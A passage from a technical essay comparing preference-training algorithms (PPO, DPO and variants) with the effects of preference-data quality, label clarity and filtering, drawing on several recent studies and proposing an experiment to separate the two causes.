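| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 | +1.5 |

PPO scored higher on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. With either algorithm, the best dataset scored 6.3 points higher than the worst. The choice of dataset accounts for about 96% of the variance among the ten average scores, and the choice of algorithm for less than 3%.

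In a like-for-like comparison, this study found a gain of 6.3 points from better data and 0.7 from PPO. This favours the data even more than the figures people often quote. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, for example, sums up the study as an 8% improvement from better data and 2.5% from PPO, but those figures have different baselines. The 8% is the gain over the model before any preference training, in the categories that improved most, while the 2.5% is PPO's largest advantage over DPO, in mathematics.

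The averages make the algorithm look less important than it is, because its effects on different skills partly cancel. PPO raised coding scores by 2.9 points and safety scores by 2.3, but lowered truthfulness scores by 2.5. On Nectar, a dataset of AI-ranked responses, it raised coding scores by 6.6 points and lowered truthfulness scores by 8.0.

PPO's advantage over DPO was as large on UltraFeedback, the best dataset, as on any other, and clearly the largest when safety is excluded. If good data made the algorithm unimportant, the advantage should have been smallest there. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* also cites the study as showing that DPO can match PPO when the data are good. These results suggest otherwise, though five datasets are too few to settle the question.

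### What else changes with the dataset

Safety scores account for much of the 9.5-point range across the 14 datasets. Training on the 2024 Chatbot Arena votes cut the model's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, and Ivison and colleagues suspect that the site's visitors tended to prefer toxic answers. If the safety category is excluded, the model trained on the 2024 votes scores slightly higher than it did before training (50.2 against 49.8), the 2023 votes move from second-last place to fourth, and the range across all 14 datasets shrinks to 5.5 points. The visitors may have had very clear preferences that conflicted with the benchmark.

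The datasets also vary in size, from about 7,000 pairs to 500,000. Cutting StackExchange from 500,000 pairs to 60,908 lowered performance by 1.1 points under DPO, and similar cuts to Nectar and HH-RLHF lowered it by 0.8 and 0.3 points. So the number of pairs can matter about as much as the choice between PPO and DPO.

The closest thing to a test of the labels alone compares two versions of UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 gave each response an overall score and separate scores for individual qualities. Choosing the preferred response by the overall score gave an average of 60.3, and choosing it by the mean of the separate scores gave 61.0. This 0.7-point difference equals PPO's average advantage, but it may not come only from the labels, because changing the scoring rule can also change which responses are paired. Two datasets from the AlpacaFarm project, one labelled by people and a larger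 one labelled by GPT-4, also gave averages 0.7 points apart.

The strength of the models that wrote the responses seemed to matter little. Ivison and colleagues built three subsets of UltraFeedback, each with 10,000 prompts, using responses from the strongest, middling and weakest models. The average scores were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively. Ivison and colleagues conclude that the judgements matter more than the responses, although a later experiment with DPO led to nearly the opposite conclusion.

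### Better reward models, similar policies

Researchers can improve a reward model by giving it more data or a larger network, which tests both explanations at once. Ivison and colleagues made both changes and then ran PPO with each resulting reward model.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Gain from picking the best of 16 responses | Policy average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 62.2 |
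| 13B, mix of six datasets | 79.8 | +7.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mix of six datasets | 73.9 | +9.5 | 61.8 |

The mix contained about 260,000 pairs, over four times as many as UltraFeedback. It raised the smaller reward model's benchmark score by almost 19 points, but the policy trained with that model was slightly worse. The larger reward model improved the policy a little, mostly through a five-point gain on grade-school mathematics. All three improved reward models were better at selecting responses, but most of that improvement did not carry over to the policies trained with them. Part of the reason may be that an accurate reward model can still be poor for training a policy, as the experiments on reward variance showed.

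Neither the additional comparisons nor the more flexible class of reward functions improved the model that users would talk to very much, so it is hard to credit either the data or the algorithm from this result.

### Nineteen alternatives to DPO

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, varied the algorithm much more thoroughly. Li did about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, all in one codebase so that implementation differences could not distort the comparison. The main test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

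Li trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with DPO and 19 variants of it, using five random seeds for each method. After correction for the number of comparisons, no variant did significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO did significantly worse, scoring 11.5 points lower. SimPO drops the reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length.

Li ranks four factors by the size of their effect: model scale is worth about 50 points, the training paradigm about 10, training on fresh responses instead of a fixed dataset about 9, and the loss function about 1. Li never varied data quality, so the study cannot show whether data matter more than algorithms, although Li advises practitioners to invest in better data instead of new loss functions.

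The figure of 1 point for the loss function also looks too low. Li states that the design could reliably detect a difference of that size, but the standard deviation of scores between seeds was typically about 2 points. With five runs per variant and a corrected significance threshold of 0.0026, a true difference would need to be about 7 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. The best variant, ORPO, beat DPO by 4.1 points, which was not significant at that threshold.

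The variants seem to differ by more than chance would allow, typically by a couple of points, although no single winner stands out. Without SimPO and the next-worst variant, the averages of the remaining 18 methods have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, while seed noise alone would produce about 1.1. In a separate set of runs with three seeds each, IPO beat DPO by 3.2 points, and the standard deviations were only 0.2 and 0.6.

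(There is some doubt about the seeds themselves. Li discovered a bug that made the data order identical in every run, and 12 of the 20 methods ended with exactly the same loss on all five seeds. Their scores still varied, so it is unclear what that variation measures.)

The other entries in the hierarchy are hard to compare. Before this training, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 20% and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 76%, so the effect of scale comes mostly from starting with a better model. The paradigm entry combines the effects of data and method, because instruction tuning used reference solutions while the preference methods used pairs that the models generated themselves.

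Li's most striking result is that the ranking of methods reverses between 3 and 7 billion parameters.

| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| Instruction tuning | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |

A practitioner who chose a method on a small model would pick the wrong one for the large model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends SimPO as the default on the grounds that it consistently beats DPO. The last column fits that claim, but the other two contradict it.

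However, the reversal has a lot to do with formatting. The scoring program counts an answer only if it appears in the expected form. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under this strict rule and 62.9% under a lenient one that accepted the answer in any form. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO leads instruction tuning by 9.4 points under the strict rule. Under the lenient rule, the lead is about 0.6 points by Li's figures for the two methods, so most of the difference between them was in how well they taught the model to format an answer.

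The differences between methods nearly disappeared on other tests. At 1.5 billion parameters, the gap between the best and worst of five methods fell from 19.3 points on GSM8K to 0.5 on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, and was also 0.5 on three general reasoning benchmarks. Li takes this to mean that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. But on the general benchmarks, every trained model stayed within 0.3 points of the untrained one, so the methods differed little there because none of them had much effect.

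### Good examples or clear comparisons?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, separated the effect of how good the chosen response is from the effect of how much better it is than the rejected one, since the two usually occur together in preference data. They gathered five responses to each prompt and scored them with a large reward model. They then built training sets with controlled combinations of scores and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each, averaging the results over three runs.

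The table lists six such sets in order of the quality of their chosen responses. The results are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers and a correction removes the advantage of longer answers. The untrained model scored 12.7.

| Average score of chosen responses | Average gap to rejected responses | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
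| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

The win rate follows the first column exactly. Better chosen responses added 7 to 9 points to the win rate when the gap was held roughly constant, while widening the gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were held fixed.

The third and fourth rows are the most direct test of clarity in any of these experiments. If we read the scores as Bradley–Terry rewards, a gap of 1.34 corresponds to a winning probability of 79%, and a gap of 4.51 to one of 99%. Moving from the smaller gap to the larger one gained 0.8 points. An important limitation is that the reward model's scores determined every winner, so even the close pairs had correct labels by that standard. With human judges, close pairs would also have more labels that contradict the true reward, so clarity would matter more.

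Pan and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones, and suppose the two are independent for each prompt. Then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, $\pi_l$ cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the best policy is $\pi_w$, so DPO only imitates the chosen responses. Rejected responses matter mainly where they overlap with the chosen ones, because making a bad response even worse changes the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ only where $\pi_w$ is already close to zero.

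They checked this by dropping the comparisons altogether. Plain imitation of the best UltraFeedback responses raised the win rate from 12.7 to 35.8. A version of DPO that compared the same responses with fresh ones from the policy reached 37.6. On a second, smaller dataset the two results were 18.7 and 19.0. On these figures, more than 90% of the improvement needed good examples and no comparisons. (Comparisons still entered indirectly, because a reward model trained on preferences had picked out the best examples.)

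Much of what people call the effect of preference quality may thus come from giving the model better text to copy, and have little to do with clear preferences or the estimator. Ivison and colleagues' finding that stronger response-writers made no difference is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Their average covers six categories, several of which preference training barely changes, but even their instruction-following scores rose by only 1.4 points from the weakest writers to the strongest. AlpacaEval may also favour the same qualities as the reward model that picked Pan and colleagues' examples, which would exaggerate the benefit.

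The source of the responses also mattered. When 10% of the data came from the model being trained, the win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4 if the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 if they were poor. The first gain is several times larger than any gain from widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses.

### Removing doubtful pairs

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) checked the labels of five public datasets against an independent reward model. In four of them, the reward model agreed with the recorded preference on only 70% to 80% of pairs. The exception was a dataset of code, where one response often contains a plain mistake.

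Like the labels that Cleanlab flagged, the other 20% to 30% aren't necessarily errors. Djuhera and colleagues note that UltraFeedback's creators found only 59% to 68% agreement between its labels and human judgments.

Even so, dropping the disputed pairs helped. They trained two models, one based on Llama and one on Qwen, on each dataset with and without those pairs, and averaged the scores on 14 benchmarks. The models trained on the smaller, filtered dataset scored higher in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.5 points, and by 0.9 on average. This is a cleaner test of label quality than comparing whole datasets, because the filtered pairs are a subset of the originals and the algorithm stays the same. The effect is again close to the difference between PPO and DPO, though the benchmarks are different. Part of the gain might come from what the reward model had already learned, which the filter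 in effect passes on to the policy.

Filtering had a larger effect when it combined several criteria. Djuhera and colleagues built a new mixture, UltraMix, by selecting for well-written prompts, a balance of tasks and agreement with the reward model.

| Training data | Llama average | Qwen average |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO, the best single dataset | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| Mixture filtered only by reward-model agreement | 51.7 | 57.8 |
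| Mixture filtered by prompt quality and task, not by agreement | 52.9 | 58.8 |
| UltraMix, all filters | 56.0 | 62.1 |

Selecting for coherent labels alone did not match the best existing dataset, but adding this filter to the others raised the score by more than 3 points. The benefit of a clear preference seems to depend on whether the prompt is worth learning from. The results have no error bars, so some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. For example, the last 3,000 pairs added to UltraMix, under 2% of the total, appeared to raise the Llama average by 0.7.

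In the largest curation effort, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs for training reward models and kept 26 million. People first verified a small set with the help of search engines and other tools. Language models then labelled more pairs, guided by similar human-verified examples, and finally reward models checked the rest for consistency.

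"Skywork-Reward-V2: Scaling Preference Data Curation via Human-AI Synergy" describes eight reward models trained on curated preference data with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2 on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model in its comparison, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. Other teams had tried modified losses on an older 27-billion-parameter model, but none of their versions beat the original's average of 71.2.

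This is strong evidence that a standard estimator can achieve top results with enough good data. It is weaker evidence about clarity, because the new models also had far more data and newer base models. Liu and colleagues report that their ablations confirm that quality contributes separately. They also found that gains on RewardBench above a score of about 80 often failed to carry over to other benchmarks. Ivison and colleagues' results suggest that these gains may not carry over to policies either.

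### Should we keep the easy pairs or the hard ones?

If RLHF works because the preferences are clear, training only on clear pairs should work well. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, found that it does. They trained a small language model, with 125 million or 500 million parameters, on a portion of the human labels in HH-RLHF. They then had the model label the remaining pairs and used the difference between its two scores for each pair to measure its confidence.

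A larger model trained on only the most confident 30% of these labels did better than one trained on human labels for all the pairs, measured by how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the answer from before preference training. On the harmlessness data, results improved steadily as the confidence threshold rose. On the helpfulness data the trend was less regular, but the top 30% still did best by a clear margin.

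Other results favour closer pairs. Pan and colleagues cite two studies in which larger gaps between the two responses improved DPO and two in which moderate gaps were best. The Skywork pipeline is designed to collect difficult pairs. For every verified pair that the current reward model gets wrong, it retrieves up to eight similar pairs for labelling. It retrieves four if the model is right with 60% confidence, and one if the model is right with 90% confidence. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared active and random selection of pairs in online DPO and found that random selection was hard to beat.

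These findings may be compatible if we separate how reliable a pair's label is from how far apart its two responses are in quality. HH-RLHF has one vote per pair and low agreement between judges, so discarding the doubtful pairs also discards many labels that most judges would disagree with. In Pan and colleagues' data, the labels were already consistent, and a wider quality gap brought almost no improvement. The Skywork team looked for hard pairs but took care to label them correctly. On this reading, a difficult pair is valuable if its label is reliable, and an easy pair is mainly useful when reliable labels are unavailable, though nobody has tested this directly.

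### The experiment that would separate the two causes

A decisive experiment would keep the prompts and responses fixed, vary only how clear the labels are, and train several estimators at each level of clarity. Researchers could do this with real judges by pooling votes. Suppose nine people compare every pair. One training set would record a single vote per pair, a second the majority of three votes, and a third the majority of all nine. For a pair like the two sky answers, the label would then favour the better answer 73%, 82% or 93% of the time.

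The experiment would train policies on each set with four methods, for instance PPO with a Bradley–Terry reward model, PPO with a classifier as the reward model, DPO, and IPO. New judges would then compare the policies' answers. If clear preferences explain the success of RLHF, all four methods should improve as the labels become clearer, and the differences between them should stay small. Those differences should persist if the estimator has an effect of its own, and the theory of near-certain preferences suggests that DPO could fall behind IPO on the clearest labels.

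Scores for many of Li's methods varied by 2 points between seeds. With that much variation, an experiment would need about 30 runs for each combination of estimator and labels to detect a 2-point difference in how much two estimators benefit from clearer labels.

Afzali and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They took the same pairs from HH-RLHF and two other datasets, labelled either by humans or by a small model, and tested both sets of labels with three losses: DPO, IPO and a version of DPO that corrects for label flips. Their main method weights each pair by the small model's confidence. If the model gives the preferred response a probability $p$ of winning, the weight is $2(p - \tfrac12)$, so a pair at 73% counts for 0.46 and a pair at 95% for 0.90. These weighted labels gave better results than the human ones across loss functions and model families, which supports the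 view that label quality matters whatever the estimator.

The support is limited, because each result comes from a single run and was judged by a reward model. All three losses are for direct methods, so the experiment doesn't test the two-stage method. The small model's confidence is only a stand-in for agreement among people. Before preference training, each model also learned to imitate the responses that its own labels marked as chosen, so better labels could have helped by supplying better examples. Pan and colleagues found that effect to be much larger than the effect of the gap.
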